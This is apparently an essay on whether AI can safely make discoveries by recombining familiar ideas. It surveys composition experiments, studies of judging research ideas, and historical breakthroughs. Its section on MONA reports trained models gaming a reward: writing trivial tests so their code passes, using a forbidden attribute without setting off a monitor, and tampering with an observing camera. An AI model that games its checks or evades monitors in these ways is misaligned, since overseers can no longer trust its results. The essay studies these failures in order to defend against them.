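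Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Yuan and colleagues found that when the model was rewarded only for single functions, it became very good at those but still failed to compose them. When it practiced compositions through next-token training on the same data, it didn't learn the general skill of composing functions either. So in this setting, the model needed both reinforcement learning and composed problems.

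The skill also carried over to a different task without practice combining that task's basic operations, provided the model already knew them. This is the most encouraging result for recombination because it suggests that a model can learn to combine parts in one field and then do the same in another. But both tasks had exact answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to fields where answers can't be checked exactly.

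This result may also help explain the poor compositional scores on OMEGA. Sun and colleagues rewarded each technique separately and never rewarded a combination, and the same kind of training also failed in the string experiment. LLaMA-2 had similar trouble combining skills after training on them one at a time, as did Lake and Baroni's networks with "jump".

*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a comparable effect with ordinary mathematics problems. It links two problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on linked pairs solved 69.4% of three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% when trained the same way on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

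Some ways of combining parts remain harder for models than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5, 7 and 2, a player could make 40 as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), which has two equal halves, or 30 as 3 × (5 + (7 − 2)), where the right side of each operation contains the next one. Reinforcement learning helped models with larger sets of numbers and with arrangements absent from training. But they mastered the balanced arrangements first and remained unreliable on those nested to the right. This may be because a model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to "3 ×" before working out the rest.

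### When reinforcement learning fails to teach composition

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the string experiment. The tasks were chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a lot if the model had first trained on some worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, it didn't help at all, even though the model could already solve the individual problems.

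The difference may be due to how often the model succeeds before training. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one. If a model correctly passes an answer from one problem to the next 10% of the time, it will solve about one in ten chains of two problems, which is plenty to learn from, but only one in 10,000 chains of five. Starting with pairs would then work where starting with longer chains fails.

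*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training more systematically. The researchers trained one copy of each model only on single-step tasks and another only on composed tasks. The tasks used data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

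The copies that practiced single steps got better at them but gained little on composed tasks, while those that practiced composed tasks improved on both. The gap between the two groups was small when a task repeated one operation, larger when it mixed insertions and deletions, and largest when a calculation split into branches whose results had to be merged later. On those branching tasks, every copy was nearly perfect at the single steps, but the score on whole tasks soon fell to almost zero as they got longer for the copy that had practiced only single steps.

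Composed practice had limits as well. He and colleagues found only modest gains on tasks that also required something new, such as handling points in several dimensions or translating a story about medical appointments into a search tree. This matters for the recombination claim because a research problem made almost entirely of familiar parts may still contain one step the model hasn't mastered, and practice at combining won't teach the model that step.

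### New abilities or better odds?

There is a dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a model or only brings out those it already had. It centers on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 2% to 60% per attempt. The improvement is large when the model gets one attempt but almost disappears when it gets 256, because the original model already has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in that many attempts.

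In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given few attempts at a problem, but that the original models caught up and often overtook them when given more. They concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. The training may even narrow the range of problems a model can solve, as seems to have happened with OMEGA's matrix problems.

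Yuan and colleagues replied that this pattern holds only for tasks the original model can already solve fairly often within k attempts, where pass@k has little room to improve regardless of training. On their harder compositions, they argue, the trained model's advantage persists with more attempts. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to be able to do something. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in a sense it can produce almost any proof even before further training. If a solution requires 20 unusual combinations of ideas and the model makes each with probability 10%, it will find the solution on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises each probability to 90%, the model will succeed about 12% of the time. One side could say that training only changed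 the odds, and the other that the original model had no such ability in practice.

The distinction matters more when no exact checker is available. With a proof checker, a developer can draw a million attempts from the original model and keep the one that is correct. A learned scorer would have to pick it out from 999,999 failures, some of which will look convincing. Training that makes good combinations more common therefore leaves the scorer fewer failures to reject, even if the original model could already produce every one of those combinations.

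### How errors accumulate

If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, the probability of completing n independent steps is pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99% it is about one in 23,000, and at 99.99% it is about 90%. Dziri and colleagues used this kind of argument to predict that accuracy would decline exponentially as tasks grew more complex.

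The same formula can also justify optimism. A model that is 99.9% reliable per step has an even chance of completing 693 steps, while one that is 99.99% reliable has an even chance of completing about 6,900. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) argues that an improvement too small to notice on short tests can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. To test execution separately from planning, the researchers gave models both the plan and the facts they needed. Larger models executed many more steps correctly, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step.

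However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier ones. Making the model larger didn't fix this, but letting it reason before each answer greatly reduced it.

Skills learned in isolation create another problem, because combining them leads to situations that the practice didn't cover. He and colleagues prove that

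P(failure) ≤ C × ε,

where ε is the error rate on single steps in practice and C measures how poorly that practice covers the situations in the whole task. If coverage is perfect, C equals the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 30 steps, the chance of failure is then at most 3%. If some situation comes up ten times as often in the task as in practice, C can be 300, and the guarantee weakens to 30%. If practice leaves out a situation completely, such as having to merge two branches, even perfect accuracy on single steps guarantees nothing.

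### Checking each step

Errors don't have to accumulate if they are corrected along the way. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 steps without error. Suppose it instead answers each step three times and takes the majority. If the mistakes are independent, its error rate drops to about 0.03%, and its chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to 74%. With five answers per step, the chance is about 99%. With nine, the model would have about a 99% chance of completing a million steps.

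In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They handled each move separately, sampling answers from the model until one had come up sufficiently more often than the others. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

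This shows that accumulating errors need not limit the length of a task. But the puzzle has a known solution that repeats a simple rule, and the prompts supplied that rule, so the system didn't have to discover any combination of ideas. Voting also can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, just as voting among experts can't correct a misconception most of them share.

Asking a model to check its own work does not always help either. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to the simplest problems on OMEGA and found that in about 38% of them, the model had reached the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. It also took shortcuts on the matrix problems. As these got harder, the share of its reasoning that consisted of calculation fell from roughly 65% to less than 40%, and it guessed instead. The calculations it did perform became more accurate, so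 better accuracy per step would not have solved the problem in that case.

### Dividing the task among many calls

A harness is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and gives it access to tools. Many harnesses include the full history in each new prompt, so the prompts get longer and less like anything in training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab studied an alternative called the Recursive Language Model. It stores a long document outside the prompt, and the main model writes a program that sends short pieces of the document to other model calls and combines their answers. For example, to count the questions of a certain type in a huge list, the program can have separate calls label a few questions each and then count the labels of that type.

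The aim is to make every call "locally in-distribution", meaning similar to what the model saw in training, even when the whole task is new. The hope behind safe recombination is similar, but it concerns what people or scorers can judge rather than what the model can do.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with this harness on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training documents had at most 64,000 tokens and the test documents up to 4 million. With the harness, the model's scores on long tasks closely followed its scores on short ones. The same model without a harness often learned the short tasks faster, but much less of its improvement carried over to the long ones.

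The method also transferred between some subjects. A model that had learned to find texts with a similar writing style was better at finding analogous mathematics problems, because both tasks involve comparing and ranking many documents. On tasks that provided correct answers for the intermediate steps, individual calls were about as accurate in testing as in training, which supports the explanation that the harness was reusing reliable parts.

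One harness learned to read a fixed selection of the document or to copy out long lists by hand, which worked on short documents but failed on long ones. Zhang and colleagues define "in-distribution" loosely, as covering any prompt that a model can reasonably answer, and they tested for it by checking whether the calls gave correct answers. The idea is therefore useful for designing harnesses but less useful for predicting success, because nobody can tell whether a call is in-distribution before seeing whether the model answers it correctly.

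The tasks also suited the method. Each had a clear rule for combining the partial answers, such as adding up labels or sorting documents by score, which a program could apply without error. The test subjects differed from the training subjects, but a similar way of dividing the work solved both. A new research problem may need a division that no one has used before, and these experiments didn't test whether a model could find one.

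## Experiments on judging new combinations

People usually have to judge research ideas before anyone has tried them, and without the exact checks used in most of the experiments above. If Judgment is true, someone who knows a field's concepts and techniques should be able to tell which new combinations of them will work. One way to test this is to have experts rate untried ideas, then carry out the ideas and compare the results with the ratings.

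### Expert ratings of untried ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 natural language processing researchers for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as reducing bias or solving mathematics problems. Many prompting methods combine familiar techniques, such as asking a model to play a role or to criticize its own answer, so the ideas are a reasonable sample of new combinations.

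The machine-written ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, but all but about 200 were near-duplicates. The model then compared its proposals in pairs over five rounds, and reviewers received the winners. For a third group, the first author picked the best machine-written proposals himself. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its source. In a small trial, experts trying to tell human ideas from machine-written ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

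On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 for novelty. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 when the model selected them and 5.81 when the first author did. This difference held up in three statistical analyses. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 and 6.44, against 6.61), but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

The study compared the model's best ideas out of thousands with fairly ordinary ideas from people. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

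The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and used one group's scores to find the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other group agreed 56.1% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement by the same measure was 66.0% for finished papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for papers on language models submitted to ICLR in 2024.

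### The same ideas after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each was randomly assigned an idea on a topic they had chosen, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know the source, reviewed the results.

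This is a direct test of how well people score untried combinations. The first reviewers worked in the field and knew its techniques, but they had no results to look at, so their scores were predictions. The later reviewers could see whether each method had actually outperformed the established ones. The average scores were:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
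|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but this final gap isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on most measures when each review counts separately, but that method overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

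The experts could not tell which human ideas would succeed, even though the average effectiveness score for those ideas hardly changed. The correlation between predicted and observed effectiveness was only 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For the overall score, the correlations were 0.16 and −0.09, respectively. AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended to be less exciting afterwards (a correlation of −0.32).

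These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. The true value of the 0.17 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Because reviewers disagree with each other, the correlations also understate their skill. If half of the variation in both sets of scores were noise, even perfect underlying judgment would produce a correlation of only 0.5. The study is therefore better evidence that experts overrated the AI ideas as a group than that they can't rank individual ideas at all.

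Si and colleagues looked for reasons in the written reviews. Before execution, reviewers often assumed the method would work and judged the paper on that basis. They paid little attention to whether the experiments compared the method with strong alternatives, or how much computing it needed. Once there were results, nearly all of them discussed performance.

Some AI ideas also included plans that were hard to carry out in full. One called for native speakers of various languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. The same thing happened with five other AI ideas and no human ones. When Si and colleagues left out all six, the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas'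 scores.

The way the AI ideas were selected may also have contributed. They had won a contest judged by a language model, which probably overrated some of them. This would inflate the human reviewers' scores only if the same misleading features, such as an ambitious-sounding experiment, also impressed them. If so, a human reviewer protects less against a learned scorer's mistakes than an independent opinion would.

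### Old combinations that look new

The AI ideas' novelty score fell by a full point after the experiments were run, even though running an experiment doesn't change how original its idea was. The score may have fallen partly because the reviewers had missed earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 machine-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with the program from the first study by Si and colleagues. The other 14 were examples that earlier research had presented as successes.

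The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if a significant part was a "mix-and-match" of two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the suspected source papers, and confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 24% of the documents. Including cases where they could not reach those researchers raises the share to 36%. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

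One of the confirmed copies was an example from the first study. It proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was a new name for a 2023 paper's weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how similar the model's different answers are to each other). None of the original reviewers noticed. They probably knew what such a matrix was, but that didn't help them recognize it under a new name or remember who had already used it for this purpose.

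The documents with a score of 4 are harder to interpret, because mixing methods from two or three papers is also how recombination produces new results. Failing to credit the sources is a fault in the writing, but the combination is still new if nobody had put those methods together before. The scoring scheme doesn't separate these two questions. The experts may also have been too suspicious, since they were told to find plagiarism. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. Because all 50 documents were machine-written, the study can't show how many human proposals would have failed the same inspection.

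Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could find the sources. They had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Given a copy and its source together, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognized about 89% of the matches. When the models had to search a database of papers for the source, the figures fell to 68.5% and 51.3%. The researchers also tried the plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar on 36 copies, and neither found any of the sources. Comparing two ideas was much easier than finding the right one to compare. Judging whether a combination is new requires knowing which combinations already exist, not just being familiar with the parts.

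### AI agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested newer systems on whole projects. They used the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was given before. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The papers' authors graded the results.

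The two agent-written papers received a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents gave up on those hypotheses after small tests with hand-picked or artificial data, and wrote papers about negative results instead. One paper concluded from a few failed signals inside the model that no useful signal existed, an inference its reviewer called "a huge leap".

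The AI reviews of the work are more relevant to Judgment. The agents repeatedly sent drafts to a separate copy of the model that saw only the paper and a review form. In 15 rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including the one about the failed signals. However, it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts thought were far worse, and it listed fatal and minor problems as if they were equally important. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also relied too heavily on an outside review tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

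The AI reviewer could therefore spot individual flaws but had trouble weighing them, which resembles the problem with interactions. The trial is weak evidence about the reviewer's accuracy, though, because both papers were bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The trial has other weaknesses. It covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core research team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, though that agent found a real dataset. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

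### Language models as judges of ideas

A learned scorer for research has to recognize good papers as well as reject bad ones. Si and colleagues measured this in their first study. They rewrote ICLR submissions as proposals and showed language models pairs of one accepted and one rejected proposal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Its accuracy was only 53.3% when they used the same method to separate the best-rated quarter of the study's untried ideas from the worst-rated quarter. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 45.0%, which is worse than guessing.

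The drop has at least two possible explanations besides the one that seems clear, that the scorer fails on unfamiliar combinations. The human ratings of the untried ideas were so inconsistent that no judge could have matched them closely. The models may also have seen some of the ICLR papers, or discussion of them, in training. All these models date from 2024, so the results don't show how well current ones would do.

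Learned scorers may also give too much weight to the wrong qualities. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research finding that reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. It also cites evidence that the models' reliability as judges varies a lot from task to task. A scorer that does well on familiar kinds of work may therefore need testing again on each new kind.

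### Scoring steps or outcomes

A scorer can judge an output one step at a time instead of all at once. Most research on this concerns mathematics problems. A scorer trained on outcomes learns to predict whether the final answer is right, while one trained on steps learns from many solutions in which people have marked each step as right or wrong.

Outcome scoring can reward bad reasoning, which sometimes leads to the right answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but doing the same in 26/63 gives 2/3, which is wrong. A scorer trained on outcomes learns to give the 16/64 solution a high score, while a scorer trained on steps can learn to mark the crossing-out as an error.

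*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that feedback on outcomes was an efficient way to get correct final answers, but that feedback on steps, or an approximation of it, helped when the reasoning also had to be correct. It recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback elsewhere.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the best-known comparison of step scoring and outcome scoring in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used 800,000 human labels for individual steps to train a system that solved 78% of a sample of problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Step scoring clearly outperformed outcome scoring, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8%. Current systems solve far harder problems, so the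 78% score is now only of historical interest.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to step scoring because judging the steps settles whether the solution is correct, unless an obfuscated argument hides an error. In a research plan, sensible steps don't guarantee a useful result. For example, recruiting twice as many participants is sensible, but it adds nothing if the questionnaire measures the wrong thing.

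*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that a step's advantage, which is how much it raises the expected final reward, can serve as an optimal score for that step. Suppose a plan has a 40% chance of success, and a certain next step would raise the chance to 55%. The step's advantage is 15 percentage points, but the same step might add nothing to another plan. An optimal step score therefore reflects how the step interacts with the rest of the plan.

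To estimate the advantage, a developer can finish the plan many times with and without the step and compare the results. This is quick for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but each research project in the execution study took about 100 hours. Alternatively, a person or a learned scorer can predict the effect of the step, but it is unclear how reliable such predictions are.

The same paper also proves that learning from outcomes requires at most a polynomial factor more data than learning from steps, which suggests that step labels may be unnecessary. That factor can still be large. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, it would be 10,000 for a solution with 100 steps. More importantly for recombination, the proof assumes that the training data adequately cover the situations the model will face, and they may not cover a new combination.

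### Approving steps without rewarding their effects

Step scores that depend on later results can also be wrong if those results are measured badly. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't want. A model can sometimes do this in one step, for example by telling users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, an early step sets up a later one, and neither would earn the high score alone. Judging a plan one step at a time is therefore risky, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to a harmful plan.

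Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for such plans without requiring anyone to detect them. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each step for everything that follows, so it increases

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

the total reward over all T steps. MONA instead trains each step i to increase only

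rᵢ + aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and aᵢ is an overseer's approval, meaning the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later. What actually happens later has no effect on the score for step i.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were correct, even if they were too easy, and another if the code passed them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, but the code passes all the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. The rewards total 1.9 with easy tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so ordinary training favors easy tests. Under MONA, the code's success doesn't count toward the score for the tests, so making them easy brings no extra reward.

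The researchers trained ten models with each method and used the same rewards for both. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests that it had no access to.

The second test was a simulated loan decision in which the model was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, although doing so would have raised its reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to use nationality without setting off a monitor that checked for this. With MONA, it did not use nationality and got about the best score possible without it. In the third test, a program that moved boxes around a grid could earn extra reward by interfering with the camera that watched it. It did so under ordinary training but not under MONA.

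Farquhar and colleagues don't give a single figure for how much performance MONA loses. By design, it earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training. True performance can still be better if the measure is flawed, as in the programming test, but it is worse if the measure is accurate. Their example of such a loss is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

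MONA restricts a model to plans whose steps make sense to an overseer beforehand. It therefore rules out combinations whose value comes from an interaction the overseer doesn't foresee, which may include many of the superhuman ones. If so, making recombination safer in this way also makes it less powerful. Farquhar and colleagues still think MONA could produce strongly superhuman systems, because recognizing a good plan is easier than devising one.

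The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model went on to decide the loan, instead of on how reasonable the step looked, the model again made hidden use of nationality. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, so developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which is the problem of grain again.

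On the grid, the researchers also varied how many future steps counted toward the score. Counting more steps improved performance but made the program more likely to interfere with the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, more future steps had to count for the program to do its job at all, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of step counts. All three settings were small. The two with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes they considered easy enough to detect.

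### Judging wholes made only of familiar parts

None of these experiments tests in isolation whether familiar parts make the whole easy to judge. The reviewers in the studies by Si and colleagues reported how well they knew the topic, but nobody checked whether they could judge each technique in a proposal correctly. If they overrated an idea, they might have misjudged either one of its parts or how the parts would work together. The tests of MONA controlled the source of the error, but they used a reward with a known flaw and did not measure how accurately anyone could value new combinations.

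A direct test would start with parts that a judge can value correctly. For prompting methods, researchers could measure how much each of 20 techniques improves a model's answers and keep the ones whose effect the judge predicts well. These would make up to 190 pairs. The judge could see the measured results for some pairs and predict the rest, which a program could then run to check the predictions. If the judge predicted the new pairs badly, the error would have to come from how the techniques interact. Repeating the test with sets of three or four techniques would show how quickly judgment gets worse as combinations grow.

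This would be cheap only because a program can measure the results. For open-ended research, people have to carry out the ideas. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between predictions and results, a study would need about 85 completed projects. At the execution study's hours and pay rates, those would take nearly 8,800 hours of work and cost about $226,000, before computing and reviews.

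## Case studies of scientific breakthroughs

The execution study took more than 4,000 hours of work to test whether 43 new ideas were good, but we already know how old ideas turned out. Historians have also used notebooks, letters and drafts to reconstruct what many discoverers had to work with and what they added. If nobody could have expressed some of those additions in the language of the time, recombination has a limit.

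### Thagard's 200 breakthroughs

The philosopher Paul Thagard makes the broadest case for recombination. His paper *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations* (1997) contrasts mundane combinations of concepts, such as "blue car", with creative ones, such as "sound wave", "bacterial infection" and "natural selection". For his book *The Cognitive Science of Science* (2012), he took 100 discoveries and 100 inventions from two popular books by Kendall Haven that list the greatest of all time. He checked whether each resulted from combining mental representations and found no exceptions.

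If the 200 cases were a random sample, exceptions would probably make up less than 1.5% of all breakthroughs. But Thagard's definition of a combination is so loose that it is hard to imagine an exception. Representations include images, sounds and feelings as well as words, and a new hypothesis combines representations if it joins concepts that nobody had joined before. By that standard, Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons counts as a combination because it joined the concept of Jupiter to the concept of a moon, even though a telescope made the discovery possible.

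Thagard and Terrence Stewart modeled combination more precisely, as convolution, an operation that merges two patterns of neural activity into a third, from which the brain can approximately recover either original. Nobody can check whether Galileo's neurons did this, so the model played no part in classifying the cases. Failed ideas also count as combinations of familiar concepts. Nineteenth-century astronomers, for example, explained an oddity in Mercury's motion by proposing a planet called Vulcan inside Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists.

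### Ideas the old vocabulary cannot express

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, held that some new theories can't be translated into the language of the theories they replace. Before Copernicus, "planet" meant a body that wanders among the stars, so the Sun and the Moon were planets and the Earth was not. An astronomer who used the word that way could not express the Copernican claim that the planets go around the Sun, because the Sun, being a planet, would have to go around itself. Redefining "planet" is easy, but Kuhn's harder cases involve several terms that people have to learn together, such as "force" and "mass" in Newton's mechanics. He thought someone could still learn the new language, as a child learns a first one, without being able to translate it.

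Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, studied how that sort of learning might work. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), a summary of her book, she argues that children are born with some concepts but later acquire qualitatively different ones. Her best-known example is counting. A two-year-old can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what most of the words mean. Over many months, the child learns that "one" means exactly one thing, then learns "two", and then "three", with the help of an inborn ability to keep track of up to three or four objects. Eventually the child notices that each word in the list stands for one more object than the word before, and extends the pattern to the rest of the list. The child can now think about exactly seven things, which neither the memorized list nor the inborn ability allowed.

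Carey calls this Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The learner first memorizes symbols that are defined only by their relations to each other, and gives them meaning later.

Jerry Fodor, who also questioned whether neural networks could combine concepts systematically, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. In his view, learning a concept means guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. A child might guess that "uncle" means a parent's brother, but only if the child already has the concepts "parent" and "brother". A learner who can state the right guess can therefore already express the concept, so Fodor concluded that all concepts are either innate or built from innate ones.

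If Fodor is right, every scientific theory recombines innate concepts. That would not help the safety case much, because innate concepts may be so fine-grained that being familiar with them doesn't help anyone judge a theory.

Carey replies that bootstrapping isn't hypothesis testing in Fodor's sense. The child never has to formulate a hypothesis about seven, because the word "seven" is already in the child's list of number words, though it doesn't have a meaning yet. The philosopher Georges Rey objected that the child must still choose among infinitely many patterns that fit the evidence, and so must already be able to represent the right one. For instance, a child who understands the first four number words could conclude that the meanings start again at one after ten. In her reply to Rey, *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), Carey maintains that bootstrapping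 creates new representational resources. The two sides disagree partly about what it means to have a concept. If being able to acquire a concept counts as having it, the child always had the concept of seven. This resembles the dispute about pass@k, where one side credits a language model with any solution it could eventually produce.

The historian and philosopher Nancy Nersessian describes how James Clerk Maxwell used mechanical models in his work on electromagnetism. In 1861 and 1862, Maxwell pictured a magnetic field as a medium full of spinning vortices. Neighboring vortices that spin the same way would rub against each other, so he put small particles between them, like the idle wheels between gears. He then made the vortices elastic and found that waves would travel through the medium at about the speed of light. He later dropped the mechanical model but kept the equations. *Abduction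 Without a Body* (Farmer, 2026) summarizes Nersessian's view that conceptual innovation happens through building and manipulating intermediate models, with the help of analogy, imagery and thought experiments.

Maxwell combined vortices and idle wheels, which were both familiar, but the electromagnetic field he ended up with consists of neither. A series of ordinary combinations and adjustments can therefore lead to a new concept. This makes the two positions less opposed than they look, but it weakens the safety case, because someone who could judge the vortices and the wheels might still be unable to judge the field.

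### A test for individual cases

To compare cases consistently, we define the parts as concepts and techniques that a specialist of the time could use without explaining them. What a breakthrough added counts as a recombination if that specialist could have stated it using those parts, with every term keeping its usual meaning. If some terms must change meaning for the statement to make sense, the addition is a new concept. This test is stricter than asking whether the words already existed, since the word "planet" existed before Copernicus but his theory changed its meaning.

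### Natural selection

Charles Darwin began reading Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* in September 1838. By then he knew these things:

- **Population:** Malthus argued that populations tend to grow faster than their food supply, so many individuals die early.
- **Variation and inheritance:** Animals of the same species differ slightly, and offspring resemble their parents.
- **Breeding:** Farmers and pigeon fanciers produce new varieties by choosing which animals reproduce.
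- **Geology:** Charles Lyell had argued that small causes acting over immense periods can make large changes.
- **Geography:** The Galápagos Islands and the nearby mainland have similar but distinct species.

Darwin added that individuals with helpful variations survive and reproduce more often, so over many generations a species changes and can split into new ones. A naturalist in 1837 would have understood all of this. Patrick Matthew had published a version of the idea in 1831, in the appendix to a book on growing timber for ships. Alfred Russel Wallace reached it independently in 1858, also drawing on Malthus.

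Historians don't agree about which ideas Darwin combined. Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he first learned the power of selection from breeders and then learned from Malthus how it could work in nature. Jonathan Hodge and David Kohn concluded from his notebooks that he made the comparison with breeding a couple of months after reading Malthus. Wallace didn't rely on this comparison, and argued in his 1858 essay that domestic animals are a poor guide to wild ones. Darwin and Wallace therefore reached the same idea by different routes, which is encouraging for attempts to find ideas by searching through combinations.

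The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that Darwin's theory needed a new concept. Earlier naturalists had treated variation as imperfect copying of a fixed type, whereas Darwin treated a species as a population of varying individuals. This is a real change, but Matthew's book suggests that people could state natural selection without it. At the level of detail used here, natural selection is a recombination, and it is a counterexample to the claim that great breakthroughs always require new concepts.

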